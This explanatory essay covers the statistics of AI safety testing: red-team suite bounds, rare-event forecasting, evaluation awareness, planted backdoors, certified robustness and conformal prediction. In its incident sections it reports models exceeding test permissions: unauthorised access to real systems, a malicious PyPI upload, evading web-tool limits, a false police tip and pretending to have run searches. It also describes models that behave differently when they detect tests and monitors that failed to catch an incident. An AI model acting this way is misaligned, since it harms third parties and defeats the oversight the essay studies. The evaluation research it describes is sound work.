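In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, often with a fixed suite of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same statistics to eight public suites. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts. If a model responds harmfully to none of them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one prompt in 174. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand would pass StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

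Kaur calculates the chance of a clean result for several harm rates and suite sizes:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 prompts. Current suites can therefore support a claim that fewer than 1% of prompts like theirs lead to harm, but they are far too small to support claims about rare and catastrophic behaviour.

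The table assumes that the prompts are independent. Many suites contain families of prompts written from the same template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. If AdvBench consisted of families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4. The suite would then carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%.

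It also matters whether testers count prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023) reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate how often a response is harmful, which is what matters to users.

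Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it checks only one response per prompt. They gave the StrongREJECT prompts to five open models. With one greedy response per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the prompts harmfully. With 10,000 responses per prompt sampled at temperature 1, it answered 74.0% of the prompts harmfully at least once. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

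An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes add up over so many samples. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, these errors alone would make about 63% of prompts appear to produce a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that the judge was more accurate than this on that model's answers, but judging errors could still explain some of the increase for the other models.

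Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They change a model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, then correct for the change. Each harmful answer x counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one. For example, an answer that the altered model gives a hundred times as often counts as a hundredth. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's harm rate for a given prompt. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to produce similar estimates.

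### When a pass counts as evidence

People often use tests to decide between two hypotheses, for example that a model is acceptable or that it is unacceptably risky. A pass helps only if an acceptable model is more likely to pass than a risky one. Asking for a cake recipe a million times wouldn't help, because both models would be equally likely to provide it.

Let q₁ be the chance that one test makes a risky model fail, and q₀ the chance that it makes an acceptable model fail. After n independent passes, the odds that the model is risky change by the factor

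((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))^n

If q₁ and q₀ are equal, the factor is 1 for any number of passes. Kaur considers a risky model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one that does so for 0.05%. Observing no harmful responses to 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model is risky by 0.77, so someone who started at a 50% probability should still believe it is risky with 44% probability. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result reduces the probability from 50% to about 7%.

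With the higher pair of rates, even one harmful response in 520 is evidence that the model is acceptable rather than risky, because a risky model would give about five on average. That one response still refutes the claim that the model cannot respond harmfully.

The formula also shows why a skilled attacker's failure can be stronger evidence of safety than a long list of passed prompts. Suppose an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is risky by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed suite would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same if risky models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%. These rates are invented, and part of the difference arises because the two harm rates are so similar. If acceptable models never responded harmfully, about 2,200 prompts would be enough.

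A high success rate isn't enough to make a campaign informative. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures provide less evidence than one failure of the expert campaign above. Testers can also easily overcount their trials. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the previous answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

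To estimate q₁, testers can run the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The estimate would be too high if the model under test behaved differently because it detected the test. Estimating q₀ is harder still because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent may take thousands of steps in one task, so even a low failure rate per step can make at least one failure likely. But some dangerous tasks, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, require the agent to succeed at several stages. Its overall chance of success is then the product of its chances at each stage, which is lower than its chance at any single stage.

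*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which testers divide a task into k stages, start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage, and run it several times. The result is reassuring if the agent fails every run. The question is what this implies about an agent that can make B attempts in deployment, each at a single stage.

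The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Let p be its chance of success at each stage, and suppose that p is small. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row, and there are about B places where such a run could start. If it keeps its progress, it needs k successes anywhere among its B attempts, and there are about B^k/k! ways to place them. The chances of completing the task are therefore approximately

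Bp^k if it starts again, and (Bp)^k/k! if it keeps its progress

The agent has 100 attempts at a four-stage task, with a 0.1% chance of success at each stage. It completes the task in about one in 10 billion campaigns if it has to start again after each failure, but in about four in a million if it keeps its progress.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to a 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four stages. An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at every stage would fail all 40 runs with a probability of 2.5%, so the calculation uses 8.8% as the worst case at 97.5% confidence. If failures send the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the task in B attempts is at most (B − 3) × 0.088^4, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises this limit to 185. If the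 agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10. Software agents can usually save their work, so the limit of 10 may often be the relevant one.

Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at a stage is never higher in deployment than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. This fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or if the outcomes of its attempts share a cause. Suppose that in one campaign out of ten the agent finds a password that makes every attempt succeed, and that otherwise every attempt fails. Separate tests of two stages would each show a 10% success rate, which suggests a 1% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 10%. The method also assumes that the agent can't skip a stage or find another route, and the tests check neither assumption.

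### Forecasting rare behaviour

Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect that behaviour nobody observed during development will become prominent in deployment because people use the models so much. The rule of three can't predict such behaviour. It gives the same bound whether the model passed every test easily or barely.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of the near misses. For each test prompt they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this into a score that rises with p:

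ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

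ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

In a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 scores above −3 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.3. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.7 to the highest score expected, so one prompt in 100,000 should score above −0.9. These scores correspond to probabilities of eliciting the behaviour of about 1 in 21,000 for the worst of 1,000 prompts and about 1 in 12 for the worst of 100,000. A developer who sampled one response per prompt would probably see no failures in the evaluation.

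Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, an extrapolation of up to almost three orders of magnitude. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation.

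The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large. A simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would elicit the behaviour more than half the time.

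The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as evaluation prompts, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this directly would cost too much.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured how likely each of eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion weights, was to begin a response with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven.

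One possible cause is that the tail bends upwards instead of following a straight line. Another is that the evaluation lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a harmful request, an evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain none, but a deployment with 10 billion will contain about a hundred. If the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, no method of fitting the line can correct for their absence.

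Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs a constraint, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one experiment without one, the forecast improved, but the highest probability that the model would leak a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

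The forecast is empirical evidence rather than a probabilistic guarantee because, unlike a Clopper-Pearson bound, it assumes that the straight line continues beyond the observed data.

### Why passes never add up to "cannot"

The bound 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is greater than zero for every n. It is about three in a million after a million passed tests and three in a billion after a billion. But a model that never fails and a model that fails only on one untested input produce the same test record. If the vancomycin network gave a fatal dose on just one of its 2^160 possible inputs, a billion tests drawn uniformly at random would have less than a 10^−39 chance of finding it.

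A hospital needs a low failure rate, and a failure that rare wouldn't matter for most patients. It matters more when an attacker is looking for it, because attackers don't choose inputs at random.

Unless tests cover every permitted input of a deterministic network, passing them doesn't prove that the network cannot fail. The proof also needs a premise connecting the tested inputs to the untested ones, such as a proved limit on how quickly the output can change as the input changes. A strong prior belief that the system has no faults can justify more confidence than the tests alone, but that belief needs its own evidence.

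## Why a model may behave differently in tests and in use

A bound on a model's failure rate from tests applies to later use only if the test inputs and conditions represent those in use. When the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the test inputs, statisticians call the change a distribution shift.

Suppose a dosing network gives the wrong dose to 5% of patients over 80 and to nobody else. If 2% of the test patients are over 80, the measured failure rate is 0.1%. On a ward where half the patients are over 80, the rate is 2.5%. In general, if no input is more than r times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing. In this example, r is 25. If some inputs that occur in use could never have come up in testing, no such r exists, and a cautious evaluator has to count all of those inputs as failures.

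An attacker deliberately makes r very large by finding an input on which the model fails and using it repeatedly. Longer tasks and new tools can have a similar effect by accident. A language model's input includes everything that has happened so far in the task, such as earlier messages, web pages and error reports, so a ten-step test contains none of the inputs that arise at step 500.

In 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents comprised seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its audits before release. It had never tried an exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and that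 mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### Telling tests from real use

Test inputs may also differ from real ones by looking like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart. If a model behaves well only on inputs that look like tests, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five closed-ended questions about each transcript, for example whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Each model's result is its AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives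 0.5, and the models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best.

Such figures depend on how the measurement is done. The models rated real conversations as more natural when Claude had written the answers. Which model wrote the answers explained 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the models under test. Questions that worked well for one model left others close to guessing, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model.

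In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six test groups, but only 5.4% of 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A simple keyword search might also have done well, so the result may reflect the tests' artificial format more than any sophisticated understanding of oversight.

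A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Williams and colleagues therefore also examined the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked. GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of runs designed to reveal scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals), compared with 0.018% of real conversations. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card reports that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

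A model that doesn't say it is being tested may still be aware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for every model the classifiers could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this internal signal grew steadily with model size across 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion weights.

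### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test undermines the result only if it changes what the model does. If it doesn't, 3,000 passed tests give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, only about 30 of the 3,000 passes are informative, and the bound rises to almost 10%.

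In an experiment on harmful behaviour by AI agents, Anthropic told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. But Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, and Claude may have been more likely to state that the situation was real in runs that were already heading towards a harmful action.

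Interventions on the model's internal activity provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's, in which strengthening or removing internal signals linked to awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also reports that such signals can be manipulated this way and that they persist when the prompts are reworded. These experiments show that something in the altered activity affects behaviour, but it may not be awareness of the test, because the same intervention could also change the model's general caution.

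The effect can also run in the opposite direction. In the most serious of the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later edited the evidence the model had seen and reran it from points in the transcript. Signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards justifying what it was doing. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often after researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

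When a model recognises a test, the measured failure rate can be too low if the model behaves better under observation, or too high if it takes risks because it treats the consequences as unreal. Knowing that the model recognised the test doesn't tell us how to correct the failure rate.

### Planted behaviour that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any machine learning model that no efficient black-box test can find. In a black-box test, testers choose inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the weights. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the trainer's secret key. Even with the clean model for comparison, such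 a tester has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which the two models differ. Someone with the key can control the output for any input by changing that input slightly.

The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can efficiently forge without the key. Cryptographers rely on this assumption but have not proved it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for certain methods that learn from random features, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Even full access to the weights and training data does not help anyone detect the backdoor in these methods, and the attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training.

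Statistical bounds for ordinary users still hold under this theorem. If these users' inputs triggered the backdoor at a noticeable rate, testers could detect it by sampling such inputs, but the theorem rules out such detection. The bounds fail only when someone with the backdoor's key chooses the inputs.

The theorem also assumes a trainer who wants to hide something. It doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces a behaviour this well hidden, or that every backdoor is undetectable. Attackers can plant backdoors by corrupting some training examples, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes these from cryptographic ones. Whether later safety training would remove a planted behaviour is a separate question.

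### Evidence from incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed actions Claude took on real websites. In some cases Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool, and submitted sensitive forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages.

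Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came to light in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026. Reviewers started with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, then added tests with intended access, and finally widened the search to less severe behaviour. The review was unfinished when Anthropic published the report. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, but it doesn't state how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour occurred. The cases therefore show that these models can behave this way, but not how often they do.

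These cases also expose a weakness in the earlier testing. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, and that most of the cases came from tests on the live internet. The tests had therefore already produced the behaviour, but only a later search found it. A passed test is evidence only about the failures that the grader checks for. For example, a benchmark that grades only the final answer gives full marks to a model that got the answer by avoiding a fee.

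The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is 10% to 36%. This interval applies to further runs of the same exercise with the model's cyber safeguards disabled, as they were in the original, and not to everyday use.

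The rate for the four earlier incidents depends almost entirely on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six harmful runs, or one in 23,500. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, one of which contained the seventh run. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, so the rate was seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. Most of the extra transcripts came from other kinds of work, and in many of them Claude had no opportunity for such an attack. Neither figure is the probability that Claude attacks a real system when it has a hacking task and an open internet connection.

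Deployment provides inputs that are real by definition, in far larger numbers than any test suite, and some of them come from determined attackers. But if there are N opportunities for a failure, the model fails at a rate p and monitors catch a share s of the failures, the expected number of reports is

N × p × s

Observers see how many failures are reported, but often don't know how many opportunities for failure there were or what share of failures were detected. Ten reports from a million opportunities could mean a failure rate of one in 100,000 if every failure is detected, or one in 1,000 if only 1% are. Detection may also be worst in serious cases. Anthropic found that monitors designed to read its models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated.

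### Measuring how representative a test is

Developers can check how well their tests represent real use. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an existing model, remove everything after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next response. An automatic grader then counts each kind of misbehaviour. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

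Replaying conversations removes most of the cues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. Williams and colleagues considered 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases of GPT-5-series models. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, compared with 7 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

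The results were weaker when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. The error arose mainly because the replay software differed from the real system. Without such differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the method considerably more accurate.

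Tools make replaying harder, because an unreleased model can't safely edit live files or send real messages. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using past records and a copy of the code. A model asked to pick the real run from each pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

Replaying old conversations can't show how a new model will behave in uses that don't exist yet or against attackers who adapt to it. The ChatGPT sample also left out business customers, API use and conversations with attached files. Like any sample, a replay will probably miss very rare failures.

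After release, developers can monitor drift by comparing recent inputs with the tested ones and repeating the tests when the two diverge. They need to do this often, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between models, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. Monitoring works best for common inputs. If a million sampled conversations contain no requests of a certain kind, a service that handles a billion conversations a day could still receive 3,000 such requests daily, by the rule of three.

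## Certificates that combine sampling with proof

A bound from passed tests depends on how well the tests represent real use, and a proof about a large network may take too much computation. Some methods partly avoid both problems by using a theorem to reduce a claim about infinitely many inputs to a claim about one probability, which they then estimate by sampling. Sometimes the testers generate the random numbers used for sampling, so they know the samples' distribution.

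### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, apply this idea to image classifiers. They start with any classifier f and define a new one, g, which returns the label that f is most likely to give when random noise distorts the image:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

The noise ε adds to every pixel value an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose that f gives the label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and that p is more than one half. Then g gives the label A to every image closer to x than

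R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker could change a thousand of them by 9/255 each without altering the label.

To see why this holds, picture the noisy copies of x as a cloud centred on x. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ. We know only that f gives the label A to a share p of the original cloud, so we have to consider the worst f that fits this fact. It would put its other labels where the cloud's density rises most after the move, which is as far as possible in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the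 share of the cloud on A's side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move. This is more than one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so A still wins. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because f might really have that flat boundary.

The argument assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size. But nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from samples. If f gives the label A to all of 688 noisy copies, an exact binomial bound gives p ≥ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. Since R follows from p without exception, the only uncertainty is the 0.1% chance that the bound on p is too high.

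In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and certifying one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, took 110 seconds. One smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the test images correctly, and for 49% it was correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of at least 3, the best classifier reached 12%. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy gets the same label, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

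The guarantee covers g, not the original network f. A single image has zero probability under the noise, so f could mislabel x itself without affecting p. The certificate therefore doesn't protect a device that runs f alone. A device can't run g exactly, so it runs f on a limited number of noisy copies of the image, takes a vote, and abstains when the vote is close. With 100 copies, this took 0.15 seconds per image and led to abstentions on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can make abstentions more common without breaking the guarantee.

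Language is harder to smooth because a prompt consists of separate tokens, and there is no obvious way to add a little Gaussian noise to a word, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains. SmoothLLM, a defence against harmful prompts, instead changes random characters and combines the model's responses to several altered copies. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of real attacks declines exponentially as more characters change rather than dropping suddenly to zero. It substitutes a weaker assumption, under which such an attack may still succeed with probability up to ε. Both certificates depend on a premise about how attacks behave, which only experiments can support. For models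 that take both images and text, the number of samples is a further obstacle, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies how much the certified radius shrinks when fewer samples are used.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, but it does not make the network more robust.

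Take a network that predicts the right dose of an imaginary drug. An engineer collects 99 patients who played no part in training and whose right dose is known, and calculates the size of the network's error for each. For 95% coverage, the engineer sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest, say 1.2 mg. If the network recommends 6 mg for the next patient, the reported range is 4.8 to 7.2 mg. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the half-width of the range is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

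P(the range contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

Conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines cases as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same in whatever order we list them. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability makes the new patient's error equally likely to have any rank among the 100 patients' errors. In 95 of these 100 ranks, the error is no larger than 1.2 mg, so the range contains the right dose. This argument holds however bad the network is, but a bad network has large errors and therefore gets wide ranges.

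The 95% is an average over patients. Suppose that the range contains the right dose for every patient under 80 but for only half of those over 80, and that a tenth of patients are over 80. Coverage is then 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, so the guarantee holds even though the range misses the right dose for half of the patients over 80. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns of this pattern, in which one group gets too little coverage and another too much.

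An engineer can fix this for a few large groups by calibrating each one separately, which takes at least 19 patients per group for 95% coverage. But it can't be fixed for every individual. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that conformal prediction can't offer a nontrivial guarantee conditional on the exact features of a case. The calibration data will almost never include a patient with the same age, weight and blood values, so without further assumptions it can't rule out that such patients need a completely different dose.

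The 95% is also an average over calibration sets. A hospital calibrates once and then uses the result for years, so it depends on the coverage it gets from its own set. *Learn then Bet* (2026) points out that exchangeability alone does not generally ensure this coverage. If the draws are independent and the errors vary continuously, the method above with 99 calibration patients has about a 2.5% chance of giving a true coverage below 90%.

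Exchangeability fails when patients change over time. If doses become harder to predict, new errors will tend to be larger than the calibration errors, and the ranges will miss the true dose more often than the guarantee allows. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) studies a version of the method that can give some calibration cases more weight, and shows that mild violations of exchangeability reduce its coverage only mildly.

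### Lower bounds on harmful output

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to a single prompt. Like BEAVER, their program explores the tree of possible responses. It runs a harm classifier on each partial response, and when the classifier flags one, the program adds that partial response's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch. Counting the whole branch relies on the assumption that a response that has become harmful remains harmful whatever follows. The flagged branches don't overlap, so the total never exceeds the true probability of harm.

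To find harmful branches quickly, the program favours partial responses whose internal activity resembles that of known harmful ones. If this guidance is poor, the program finds fewer harmful branches, but the bound still holds. The bound therefore needs no confidence level, though it is certain only for harm as the classifier defines it. In most experiments the classifier was a short list of words. A response that warned the user about the law still counted as harmful if it then named a listed item.

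Nazeri and colleagues compared their bounds with ordinary sampling, giving each method 1,000 generated tokens per test. For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, sampling produced no harmful responses and a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.2%. The search proved that the probability of harm was at least 4 in 10 million, so a service that received this request 10 million times would produce at least four harmful responses on average. For a similar request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the proved bound was only about 2 in 100 trillion, which adds little because softmax already guarantees a probability above zero.

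Sampling does much better than the search when harmful responses are common. For another request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response in 10% of samples, with a confidence interval from 2.7% to 23.5%. The search proved a lower bound of about 6 × 10^−16, probably because the harmful responses had many different wordings, each very improbable, and the search found only a few of them.

A lower bound on the probability of harm can't show that a prompt is safe, but the sampled upper bound of 5.2% does limit that probability, with 95% confidence. Wadhwa and colleagues tested their own implementation of the Nazeri search on 50 prompts designed to elicit toxic text from Gemma-3-12B. With the same budget, the search showed that 20 of the prompts were risky, while BEAVER showed that 47 were.

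### An upper bound for every prompt

Both of these methods deal with one prompt at a time, but attackers can choose any prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound that holds for all prompts. Its method, VALID, is meant for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions.

VALID uses two models. L is a capable general model that reads the user's prompt x. G is a small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted topic, and it never sees the prompt. L proposes a response y of N tokens, and the program returns it only if

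L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where k is a threshold that the developer sets. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total, and after that the program declines to answer. The probability that the whole system M returns y then satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y), for every prompt x

The proof starts with a single attempt, in which L proposes y with probability L(y | x). The program returns y only when that probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so over T attempts the chance of returning y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so no prompt can raise it.

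Suppose k = 2, T = 1 and the response has 20 tokens. If the response is off topic and G gives each token a probability of 0.01, the bound is (4 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−28. If it is on topic and G gives each token a probability of 0.25, the bound is 1, which is no restriction.

In their medical experiment, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as L and a guide model with 184 million weights. General-knowledge questions and answers on other subjects represented the forbidden responses. They set the threshold so that no prompt could give any of these responses a probability above 10^−5. The system then rejected 15% of legitimate medical responses. On a medical benchmark that counts an answer only if it is correct and passes the filter, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of 10^−10, it fell to 47.7%.

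The limit applies to each response separately, so it is much weaker than it may look. For example, Emde and colleagues recommend a limit of about 10^−9 for a service that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. At that limit, any one forbidden response would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But if 10,000 different forbidden responses each had that probability, the service would produce about 3,000 of them a year. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden responses would limit their total probability, but there are far too many to list.

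For any given response, the bound follows by deduction from the two models' probabilities. Extending it from the forbidden responses in the dataset to all the others is an empirical step. Those others include padded versions that an attacker might design so that the guide model assigns them a higher probability. The guide model also does not use context. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to a question about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. Because a small guide model may not distinguish a sentence from its opposite, VALID can keep a medical chatbot on topic without making its advice correct.

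### Sampling the prompts

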